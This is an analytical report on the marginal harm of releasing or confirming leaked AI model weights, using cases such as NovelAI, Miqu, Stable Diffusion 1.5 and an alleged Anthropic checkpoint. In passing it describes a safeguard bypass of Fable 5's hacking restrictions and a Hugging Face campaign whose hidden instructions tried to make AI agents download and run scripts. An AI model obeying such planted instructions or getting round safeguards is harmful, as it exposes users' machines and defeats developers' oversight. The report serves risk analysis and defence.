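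The differences likely have several causes. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, or the questions can end up in the training data, and either makes the models look closer to the leaders than they are. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but fell far behind on cybersecurity and mathematics. Long tasks also seem harder to catch up on than short ones. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking problems but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulations than short problems and can't tell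 whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking ability or because it lost track of a long plan.

A time lag also doesn't directly measure the distance to today's best model. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score, and the leading closed model may now score much higher. In November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on one widely used index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The commentator thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that open models are fewer months behind than they used to be, "but the months are denser now". A release that puts a model into circulation four months early can therefore matter more than it would have two years ago.

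To turn a lag into a waiting time, an analyst has to know when a closed model first reached the leaked model's level. If the lag is four months and the leaked model had been on sale for two months before the official release, its open equivalent is about two months away, and the release adds 0.002 harms. If the developer had never launched the model, and it was three months ahead of anything the public could use, the wait is about seven months and the release adds 0.007 harms. Publishing the weights of an unreleased model is therefore more dangerous than a comparison with today's public models would suggest.

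Past lags may be a poor guide to the next one. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, but it warns that these gaps do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag of Chinese models might widen to nine months, as the US restricts their developers' access to chips and American companies make distillation harder. A closed developer therefore has some control over this baseline too, because protecting its models from distillation delays their open equivalents and makes a release of its own weights more harmful by comparison.

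The calculation also spreads the year's harm evenly over twelve months. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before everyone has the same abilities. If defenders use this time well, an attacker with a new model does the most damage in the first few months. If half of the year's added harm falls in the first four months, the release adds about 0.006 harms instead of 0.004.

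### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic argued about a closed model in terms that apply closely to leaked ones. Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous hacking abilities. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of those safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

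Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) compared the model with its competitors. The company argued that the bypass had revealed only a few minor software flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do as much. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Later in June, Anthropic reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested had reproduced the one demonstration of how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

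The letter to Anthropic did not detail the government's concern, so the government's side of the argument comes mostly from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials say that the bypass unlocked the stronger version's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic did not take their concerns seriously enough. A source close to the company disputed that it had refused to fix anything. The officials seem to have compared Fable 5 with the product Anthropic had promised, whose safeguards would hold. Anthropic had made that comparison easy by describing its first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had made the legal case against itself.

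Part of the dispute was about facts. If the bypass gave access to everything Mythos 5 could do, Anthropic's defence fails even by its own standard, because the company says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. If the bypass exposed only what Anthropic described, the judgement depends on the baseline. The bypass added almost nothing to what other public models could do, but it was a failure, though perhaps a minor one, compared with a Fable 5 whose safeguards held. Anthropic's test results support its account, but the company ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from them.

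GPT-5.5 is a weaker baseline than Kimi K2.7, which is on Anthropic's later list. GPT-5.5 is closed, so OpenAI could block the same behaviour, and a government could order it to. No government can recall Kimi K2.7, because it is an open-weight model. Only the comparison with Kimi K2.7 therefore shows that restricting Fable 5 would not put attackers at a lasting disadvantage.

Restricting the best closed models still gives defenders some months, and the value of those months depends on how defenders use them. Open models can certainly help with a good deal of ordinary hacking. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Some observers, however, concluded that restrictions on closed models had become pointless. Uren argues that trying to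 keep dangerous models from criminals is an unwinnable battle, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) quotes Danny Jenkins, a security company's chief executive, saying that only organisations that need to test their own systems had felt the restrictions.

The government lifted its last controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that the company said blocked the bypass more than 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government seems to have decided that the models had become safe enough, rather than agreed that rival models were just as bad, so neither side had to give up its baseline.

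Anthropic is helping to write a standard that includes a baseline. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has proposed scoring each bypass partly on "capability gain", meaning how far it takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models. By that measure, the same bypass becomes less serious whenever a good open model comes out.

Defenders of open weights noticed that the argument resembled their own. In July, 25 companies signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models, and others soon joined them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that Anthropic had not signed, though it had made the letter's case on its own behalf six weeks earlier. The parallel does not extend to correcting mistakes. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours, repaired it and brought it back in under three weeks.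 A developer that publishes leaked weights because it wrongly believes other models are just as good cannot withdraw them.

### Limits on total risk

A regulator whose job is to keep the yearly risk of some disaster below a fixed level needs to limit the total risk, whichever model a criminal uses. Once the total is near that limit, even small additions are unacceptable. Suppose the limit is 0.09 serious harms a year. In the invented example, the leak brings the total to 0.08, and an official release would add 0.0125, bringing it to 0.0925. The regulator should forbid the release because it would exceed the limit, even though the increase is modest.

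Tse and colleagues take this kind of approach, using "red lines" for outcomes that nobody should accept and "yellow lines" for early warnings that a model is approaching a red line. They argue that developers of open-weight models should act on weaker warning signs than developers of closed ones, because releasing the weights removes most of a developer's means of limiting misuse. They also say that nobody has yet set risk limits specifically for open-weight models.

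A fixed limit works badly if the total has already passed it. The leak alone would exceed a limit of 0.07, and forbidding the release would not bring the total back under it. The regulator would still need an estimate of marginal risk to decide whether to focus on stopping the release, on takedowns, or on helping likely victims protect themselves. If an equally able open model were four months away, forbidding the release would keep the rate of harm below a limit of 0.09 only until that model arrived. After that, the regulator would have to deal with the other model's developer or with the victims' defences.

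## What an official release adds to a leaked copy

In the invented example, 400 of the 1,000 would-be misusers can't use the leaked copy, and an official release gives 250 of them a working one. In a real leak, the number who can't use the copy depends on the obstacles they face. People who argue that a release changes nothing assume that nobody can recall the weights and that misusers already have them or can get them. The first assumption is nearly always right, although removing copies can still make a model harder to find. The second is roughly right for skilled criminals and governments, but often wrong for people who have never run a model.

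The closest real case is NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and making anime-style pictures. Unlike Meta, it eventually published what appears to be the model that had leaked.

### NovelAI's first image model

NovelAI made its first image model by training Stable Diffusion further. The model leaked in October 2022. Within days, NovelAI explained in *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion* how it had changed the architecture and the training, which gave people with the leaked files some official documentation.

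The developer, Anlatan, also tried to get copies removed. On 30 November it complained about a code repository that linked to the leaked files and contained some of the company's server code, according to a notice published by GitHub (2022). The complaint also listed 23 copies of the repository that other people had made. Anlatan had caught the same user once before.

By then the weights were also spreading inside other models. Hobbyists often merge image models by averaging their weights, then merge the results again. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked the maker of one such model whether it contained NovelAI's. The maker, who had forgotten which models went into it, replied that the leaked model was not the base but could be somewhere in the mix. NovelAI could hardly have recalled its weights from a model like that. Many users believe that most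 anime-style models of the time descend from the leak, though there seems to be no systematic count.

On 20 August 2024, 22 months after the leak, NovelAI uploaded the weights of its V1 anime model to Hugging Face under its own name. The company called it "our oldest anime model" in *nai-anime-v1-full* and offered it for research and personal use. Two licences apply together, and one rules out commercial use. The model was well out of date by then. NovelAI had released V3 in November 2023, according to the community guide *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, and NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* now lists V1 as retired and V5 as current.

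The official files were incomplete and could not produce a picture on their own. An image model of this kind has three main parts. The text encoder turns the user's request into numbers, the Unet starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a compressed picture is left, and the VAE turns that picture into pixels. NovelAI published only the Unet and the VAE, and told users to copy the rest from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Users also had to change a setting so that their software read the text encoder's second-to-last layer, as the model expects. A volunteer, TechnoByte, made the files more convenient by repackaging this and two other official NovelAI releases, each as a single, smaller file, in *nai-furry-anime-safetensors*.

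The official weights are very likely the same as the leaked ones. NovelAI's description is consistent with this, and the guide to V3 uses "leaked" and "V1" as two names for one model. But NovelAI didn't mention the leak on the model's page, the guide is anonymous, and nobody seems to have published a comparison. Someone with both sets of files could make one fairly easily by loading both models and comparing them layer by layer, allowing for rounding if one copy stored its numbers less precisely. Checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, wouldn't help if the files were in different formats, because they would differ even if the weights were identical.

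### What the download figures can show

The official release attracted little visible interest. Three months after the upload, the model had 48 likes on Hugging Face, and by the following April it had 58 likes and one discussion thread. Three of the site's demo apps used it. Hugging Face did not offer to run it on its own servers, because the model had too little activity.

Likes are a poor measure of use, and downloads are not much better. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open language models, explains why download counts can be too low or too high. A company can download a model once and run it on its own servers for years, and other sites host copies that Hugging Face doesn't count. But bots and automated software tests repeatedly download the same files, which inflates the figures, especially for small models. Hugging Face did not track downloads of TechnoByte's repackaged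 version.

Even an exact count would not measure how much the release added, because it would combine people who already had the leaked files with people who had never been able to use them. It would also combine hobbyists with people who meant harm.

NovelAI's release probably added very little. The leaked weights had been spreading for almost two years, much better image models were available, and the official files took more work to set up than many of the alternatives. An official release in the first week after the leak would have added more, because it would have reached people who had not yet found the files, and the model was still one of the best of its kind.

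### Seven obstacles to using a leaked copy

An official release can remove at least seven kinds of friction. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each one holds back four groups of people. The criminal group covers only those with some technical skill, because criminals without any are in much the same position as novices.

| Obstacle | Curious novices | Criminals | Firms | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
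| Finding the files | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Links that go dead | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Fear of malware | Strong | Some | Strong | Weak |
| Missing or quantised parts | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Poor documentation and software support | Strong | Some | Some | Weak |
| Cloud providers' refusal to host | Strong | Some | Strong | Weak |
| Legal risk | Some | Weak | Strong | Weak |

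Finding a leaked model is easy for people who spend time on forums where such files are shared. Someone who reads about the leak in the news has to find a working link among dead ones, and torrents stall once nobody is sharing the files. An official page is the first result of a web search and usually stays up. An evening of searching is little trouble for a criminal who expects to make money from the model, but a novice who is only curious may give up after trying two links.

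Fear of malware is reasonable. After the Claude Code leak of March 2026, criminals set up fake downloads of the source code in less than 24 hours, according to TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust Claude Code Lures and GitHub Release Payloads*. The downloads contained Vidar, which steals data from the victim's computer, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through that computer. The same group had been impersonating more than 25 software brands since February. *Fake Claude code leak on GitHub pushes Vidar malware* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes the targets as curious developers, who presumably know more about computers than most people looking for leaked weights. A careful criminal can open suspicious files on a spare machine, but most firms would forbid their staff to download them at all.

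Skilled people can often work around missing parts by borrowing a tokenizer from a related model or working out the architecture from the shapes of the weights. Quantisation is harder to undo, because the discarded precision is gone. If the alleged Anthropic checkpoint of November 2026 is genuine and quantised, as the person who posted it claimed, an official release at full precision could give even a state with excellent engineers a better model. The full-precision weights would also be a better starting point for fine-tuning.

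For less skilled users, however, a quantised copy can be more useful than full-size weights. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studied models with their refusals removed and found that volunteers had repackaged each original into smaller formats 2.4 times on average. Developers built new apps more in response to these smaller versions than to the original uploads. Full-size official weights may therefore do little for novices until someone shrinks them, and volunteers may already have shrunk the leaked copy.

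Documentation and software support save time and prevent mistakes, such as the poor default settings that misled early users of the leaked LLaMA. With an official release, the makers of popular programs can test their software against the developer's own files and openly advertise that it works. Support for a leaked model can catch up as users share instructions, but volunteers may have to do more work for each new piece of software.

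Cloud providers matter most for models that are too large for a home computer. A criminal can rent a server and load the weights without telling anyone what they are, but a novice needs someone else to set up a website for using the model, and a reputable company will not openly offer a stolen one.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, give an idea of who uses such websites. They set up free image-editing tools on Hugging Face that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, and 73% were sexual. Of those, 83%, or about three in five of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded image. They had not advertised the tools for this purpose. The experiment did not involve a leaked model, and some visitors may have been able to install one themselves. But it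 suggests that many people will attempt this kind of abuse if they only have to upload a photo.

Legal risk matters most to firms, which have assets to lose and customers who ask where a product came from. It hardly matters to someone already breaking the law. A licence removes the risk of a copyright claim by the developer, although trade-secret and export rules may cause separate problems.

Small obstacles can add up. If novices had to get past all seven, and one in ten gave up at each, fewer than half would get a working copy. An official release does not remove every obstacle. It does not make a large model run on a small computer, and it may come with as little help for beginners as NovelAI's did.

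### Why a state gains little and a commercial service gains much

An official release gives an intelligence agency almost nothing beyond better-quality files. An agency that wants a leaked model can assign people to find it, inspect the files on isolated machines, write the missing code and run the model in its own data centre. It doesn't need a hosting company's permission, and a copyright claim is unlikely to deter it. If it cares enough about the model, it may have stolen a copy before the leak.

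By contrast, a start-up that wants to sell access to the same model needs more than the files. It can download them on the first day, but it can't build a business on them while its cloud provider, payment processor, investors or customers might object. An official release that permits commercial use removes most of these objections.

Most firms aren't misusers, but their gains from a release still matter for an estimate of harm because firms take models to people who could never have run the weights themselves. If a release lets ten companies offer a leaked image model on their websites, it may do most of its harm through their customers, even if none of those customers downloads anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that such websites often lack filters. The makers of only 3% of the popular Hugging Face tools they examined had added code to check the output for explicit content, and none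 of the tools checked the input.

The licence therefore affects how much risk a release adds. NovelAI's terms kept honest companies from selling access to V1, which was the main way it would have reached novices, but they would not have stopped a company willing to ignore them.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows what a clear licence makes possible. In October 2022 Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had provided the computing power, asked for the model's removal and called the release a leak of its intellectual property. julien-c, a Hugging Face staff member, flagged the page as disputed and invited both companies to respond in public.

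Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He wrote that the model continued research that Runway and a university group in Munich had already published, and that it carried the same open licence. He thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

This was a dispute between partners over who could publish a model, rather than an ordinary leak. Version 1.4 was already public, which makes it a strong baseline for judging what 1.5 added. One person in the thread argued that it was too late to prevent misuse after 1.4, because people had quickly learned to turn off its filter for sexual images.

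When the dispute ended, version 1.5 had a licence that allowed people to copy it, alter it and offer it as a service. The hosting company DeepInfra then sold access to it (*stable-diffusion-v1-5*). When Runway later took down its page, other people reposted the model. ZXC172 describes one copy as an archive of the original (*stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*), and flishh offers another with instructions for current software (*Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). These people could post openly, whereas someone who reposts a leaked model has to expect a copyright notice. This is one reason an official release is likely to stay available longer than a leaked copy, even if the developer withdraws it.

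### Whether takedowns reduce use

Takedowns rarely remove a popular model from the internet, partly because people repackage it. In the study of uncensored models, other people had turned one uploader's 192 originals into roughly 1,800 compressed versions. Removing the originals would leave all of those versions online.

VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns text into realistic speech, is a typical case. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, the company said in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways it had not intended. It also withdrew the larger version of the model, which has about 7 billion weights. Someone had already copied that version, and the copy kept Microsoft's permissive licence, according to *vibevoice-models*, a page that collects the VibeVoice models.

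Microsoft left the weights of the smaller version online but disabled the demo. In 2026 that version still had about 35,000 downloads a month, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face. A newer and even smaller speech model, with its code and demo still available, had about 649,000. The missing code may not explain the difference, because the two models do different jobs and automated downloads tend to inflate the figures for small models.

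Leaked source code can survive takedowns in a different form. Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of its leaked Claude Code files removed from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, but a programmer used AI to rewrite the program in other languages. Merging or fine-tuning leaked weights can have a similar effect, because it produces new files that a hosting site cannot recognise by comparing checksums.

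The best evidence that removal can still help comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to produce images of identifiable people. Civitai hosted the overwhelming majority, so one company's policy could affect most of the supply. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new laws, Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* judged that this would seriously damage the trade in non-consensual sexual images.

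Civitai had given users some warning of the deletions, and they set out to save the models. Hundreds of people joined a Discord channel to coordinate, and someone wrote a program to upload models in batches. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had counted at least 50,000 deleted models, so roughly one in ten was back on that site two months later.

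The models had also become harder to find. The uploaders gave them meaningless names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name found nothing. Users had to know about a separate index that the archivists had made. That would probably put off someone acting on impulse, though it is little trouble for a committed abuser.

The one-in-ten figure probably overstates how well takedowns would work against a famous leaked language model. Volunteers probably rescued the most popular Civitai models first, so the surviving files may account for more than a tenth of use. They also had to spread their efforts over 50,000 files, whereas thousands of people may want to save the same leaked model. 404 Media counted files, not images or victims. A better study would measure how much abusive material people made before and after a removal.

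Still, the evidence is enough to show that takedowns can be useful even when some copies survive. A developer gives up this option if it publishes the leaked model under a licence that allows copying, because it can no longer ask a hosting site to remove files it has given people permission to share.

### Clean files and safer versions

An official release can also prevent some harm. For example, people who want the model no longer have to download it from strangers. Some older file formats can run hidden programs when a user opens the file, but NovelAI published its weights in safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. For an image model with mostly harmless uses, protecting thousands of curious people from malware might outweigh the small amount of extra misuse. However, clean files also protect criminals from malware, and they don't help the victims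 of a more dangerous model.

A developer could also publish a safer version, hoping to draw people away from the leaked one. It might train that version to refuse harmful requests, or add a watermark or fingerprint that helps investigators trace its output or later copies. Tse and colleagues warn that such signals are harder to preserve in open-weight models than in closed ones. According to the page that preserves VibeVoice, Microsoft built several protections into the weights, including an audible announcement that AI had made the recording and a log of users' requests. The claim about the log can't be right, since weights on someone's own computer don't send data back to Microsoft.

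People who want to misuse a model have little reason to switch to a version that makes misuse harder. Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out in November 2022, a month after version 1.5. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of its training data, and the new model was also worse at imitating named artists and celebrities. Its images were noticeably better, according to Meyer (2022) in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*. Many users still disliked it, as the title of The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* indicates. In the Hugging Face thread about version 1.5, someone had predicted that restrictions would lead fewer people to upgrade. If ordinary users stayed with the old model because the new one was less flexible, people who wanted sexual images of celebrities had even more reason to stay.

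NovelAI published both the Curated version of V1, which it had trained on cleaner images, and the Full version, which it said might depict "cruder concepts" more easily. It did not try to steer people towards the safer version, and anyone who wanted cruder images could download the Full one.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the official version gives misusers only half as much extra help as the leaked one, adding 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 20,000 to each person's yearly chance of causing serious harm. Its 250 new users would then add 0.00625 expected harms a year. Each existing user who switches to the safer official version removes 1 in 40,000, so 250 of the 600 existing users would have to give up a tool that works better for their purposes to cancel out the harm from the newcomers. More of them would have to switch if any newcomers removed the safeguards by fine-tuning, or downloaded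 a version from someone who had.

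## What official confirmation adds

Confirming that leaked files are genuine changes what people know but removes almost none of the obstacles that an official release would. Links still go dead, reputable hosting companies still refuse the files, and no licence covers them. The fourth premise of the argument that a release changes nothing is that this knowledge is useless to would-be misusers, because they can test the files themselves or don't care who made them. That is usually right for a small model, but it is less safe to assume when a test costs tens of thousands of dollars.

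### When a doubtful copy is worth trying

Suppose someone finds files that may or may not be a powerful stolen model. Trying them costs the same whether or not they are genuine, but it only pays off if they are. An attempt is worthwhile if

> chance that the files are genuine > cost of trying ÷ value of success

The cost includes only what the person spends before finding out whether the copy is genuine. The value is what a genuine copy would then be worth to them, minus the expense of running it.

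For example, a criminal expects to make $300,000 with the model if it is real, but would have to spend $50,000 on hardware and technical help to find out. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance that the files are genuine is above 50,000/300,000, or about 17%. If the criminal puts that chance at 5%, an attempt would lose $35,000 on average, so they leave the files alone. If the developer then confirms the leak, the chance rises to nearly 100% and the attempt is worth about $250,000.

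If trying the files costs only $50, the threshold is under 0.02%. The criminal's 5% belief is already 300 times the threshold, so they will probably have tried the files before the developer says anything.

| Cost of trying | Belief needed | With a 5% belief | After confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.02% | Tries | Tries |
| $5,000 | 1.7% | Tries | Tries |
| $50,000 | 17% | Does not try | Tries |
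| $400,000 | Over 100% | Does not try | Does not try |

Official confirmation matters most for models that are expensive to test, unless they are so expensive that even a genuine copy would not be worth the cost.

Some people would gain more than $300,000 and others less. If a test costs $50,000 and everyone thinks there is a 5% chance that the weights are genuine, only people who stand to gain more than $1 million will try. After confirmation, anyone who stands to gain more than $50,000 will. Confirmation therefore adds the people who stand to gain between $50,000 and $1 million, who could include many professional criminals. If a test costs $50, confirmation adds only people who stand to gain between $50 and $1,000.

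A cheap preliminary test can have much of the same effect as a confirmation. Suppose the criminal can pay $500 for a check that every genuine model passes and 95% of fakes fail. If the files pass, the chance that they are genuine rises from 5% to 51%, well above the threshold. Paying for the check and continuing only after a pass earns about $9,600 on average, so a criminal who would not have risked $50,000 on a rumour has a reason to start.

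Once somebody with spare hardware has run the model and posted convincing samples, others no longer have to pay to test it themselves. The developer's confirmation then matters mainly to people who don't trust anonymous posts. For a model that many people can afford to run, the first convincing samples may appear within a day.

### Miqu

On or about January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", and others suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose. The model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes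 an unexpected powerhouse*.

Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked the model. He described it as a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He also commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding the model's removal.

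Mensch's confirmation probably led few additional people to try the model. At half a byte per weight, its 70 billion weights take up about 35 gigabytes, so a hobbyist could rent a suitable GPU for a few dollars. Users could see that the model was good without knowing who had made it. The small effect of the confirmation is an inference from the rental cost, since nobody seems to have compared downloads before and after his statement.

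Mensch revealed that the model was old, that Mistral had made progress since, and that the copy contained a watermark, which might help the company work out who had leaked it. Users could not easily have found this out by testing. His joke about attribution may also have reassured some firms that Mistral would not sue them, although it did not give them a licence to use the model.

### Numbat

The alleged Anthropic checkpoint of November 2026 would be far harder to test. The uploader, burner22, posted it to Hugging Face as "numbat" and described it as a copy from Anthropic's next training run, for a model in the same class as Mythos. The files supposedly come from step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000, about 93% of the way through pretraining. They total about 7.72 terabytes, and burner22 says that just holding them takes about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

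burner22 gives four reasons to believe in the upload. The first is that the name was already known as an Anthropic codename. But anyone could have copied it from the Claude Code source that Anthropic accidentally published in March. By 1 April, gu-log's *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) had quoted a comment in that code, "Remove this section when we launch numbat." The newsletter item *Inside Claude Code* also listed Numbat as an unreleased model.

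The second reason is that the architecture is what one would expect from Anthropic's next model, but a well-informed forger could also arrange that. The other two reasons are that the numbers in the files follow the rules of their format and that the file sizes match the index. These checks would expose a careless forgery, but a program can fill files with consistently formatted numbers that no training run produced.

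The page also gives two sizes for the model. burner22 claims about 14 trillion parameters, or weights, while Hugging Face displays 6.8 trillion. The file format probably explains the difference. It uses four bits per weight, so each byte holds two weights, and software that counts bytes would report about half the true number. With a one-byte scaling factor for every 16 weights, 14 trillion weights would take up about 7.9 terabytes, close to the declared total. The discrepancy is therefore poor evidence that the model is fake, but explaining it doesn't show that anyone trained the model.

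By early December, nobody seems to have published a test that settled whether the upload was genuine, and Anthropic does not appear to have commented on it by name. It came closest on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that the delay did not result from any safety or security incident, or from "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

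Amodei denied that a leak was a reason for the delay, which leaves open whether any weights had leaked. But if Anthropic had just lost a nearly finished copy of its next model, it would be strange for the loss to play no part in a decision about protecting weights. Amodei also had a legal reason to choose his words carefully. Anthropic had been listed since 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and investors can sue over misleading statements. His timetable is also hard to reconcile with burner22's story. If Anthropic had postponed the model's pretraining until January, the model could not have been 93% pretrained in November, so burner22's checkpoint would have to come from another run.

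However, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in late October that red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. That makes theft somewhat easier to believe, but reading employees' messages requires far less access than copying 7.7 terabytes of weights. On balance, the evidence suggests a fake but doesn't rule out a leak.

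If the files are genuine, confirmation could matter much more than it did for Miqu. A criminal who saw a 5% chance that they were genuine would hesitate to rent 85 chips, but might not after a statement from Anthropic. Still, testing a model can cost much less than using it. Numbat supposedly has 1,224 small parts called experts in each layer, and only about 4% of them are used for any given token. A patient tester could leave the weights on a disk and read in the experts as needed. At 7 gigabytes a second, that would take about 45 seconds per token. This is far too slow for a business, but a tester could generate 100 tokens in an hour and a quarter, which would be enough to tell fluent text from gibberish.

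Testing may also get easier as AI models learn to inspect other models directly. In November, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and colleagues described how GPT-6 Astra had determined from a small model's weights that the model played the video game Pong, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. The models inspected were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so it probably can't authenticate a 14-trillion-weight checkpoint yet.

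Rival developers would gain from confirmation even without running the model. The files burner22 uploaded include a description of the architecture, part of a training log and some evaluation results. Rivals can already read these files, but they have no good way to check that they came from Anthropic. If the company confirmed the whole upload, rivals would learn how it builds its models.

### Why file sizes prove little

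A hoaxer can upload several terabytes of fake model files with little effort, though their size may lead people to think they are real. *vacuum-16t* demonstrates this. The model has 16.5 trillion declared weights and 8.25 terabytes of data, more than Numbat, and every weight is zero. Hugging Face's upload system recognises identical blocks of data and transfers each one only once, so the uploader had to send only about 692 kilobytes.

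Hugging Face calculates the number of weights from the headers, which list the dimensions of each block of numbers, and does not read the numbers themselves. Another joke model, *the largest*, is a 59.4-megabyte file, but the site lists it as having about 2.7 × 10^157 weights, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Anyone who opened a file full of zeros would notice that it was fake. A more careful forger could repeat a block of random numbers, which would look plausible in any one of Numbat's 772 main files, but comparing several files would expose the repetition. A forger could also pad a small open model with extra weights that do nothing, and this fake would write sensible text. To rule that out, testers would have to show that the leaked model could do things the small model couldn't.

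One check burner22 suggests reads the total size from an index file, which shows only what the uploader wrote there. Download counts are no better as evidence. The Numbat page showed 5,846 downloads in a month, but Hugging Face can count fetching only a small settings file as a download, and even *vacuum-16t* had 827.

### The danger of running an uploader's code

The main Numbat files are in the safetensors format, which cannot run programs, but the model has an unusual architecture, so burner22 also supplies Python code for loading it. One suggested method uses a setting that tells the user's software to trust and run that code. The code could then do anything on the computer that the user could, such as copy passwords or the keys to a company's cloud account. An attacker could do this without having trained a model, and a famous name on the page would attract more victims.

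A working model can also come with malicious files. A Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), describes a scan of 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories that found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the campaign that the researcher, Düzgün, studied most closely, attackers had hidden a Windows program after the end of the weights, where the software that runs the model ignores it. They had also altered the chat template so that every answer began with a command. A user who copied and ran it would install a program that steals passwords and watches through the webcam. In a second campaign, attackers used hidden instructions to try to get AI agents to download and run a script.

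Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share, although a scan can detect only the threats it was designed to detect. Attackers can also create lures quickly. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog found 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that led visitors to password-stealing software. The attackers seem to have expected each batch to survive only a few days.

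A careful tester therefore inspects the weights without running any of the supplied code, or writes a new loader and runs it on an isolated machine. This makes testing more work, which is one more reason confirmation could matter for Numbat. But even accurate confirmation that the weights are genuine would not make it safe to run the code a stranger posted with them.

### Attention hazards

Confirmation affects people who knew about the files but doubted them. It may also reach people who would not have heard of the files if the developer hadn't commented. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk created by drawing attention to dangerous ideas or data that are already known. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless options for a good one, and pointing to one of the more powerful options shortens the search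 even if it was already public.

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many with exaggerated descriptions, and a criminal can't examine them all. If Anthropic confirmed that one particular upload was its next model, the news would make headlines around the world.

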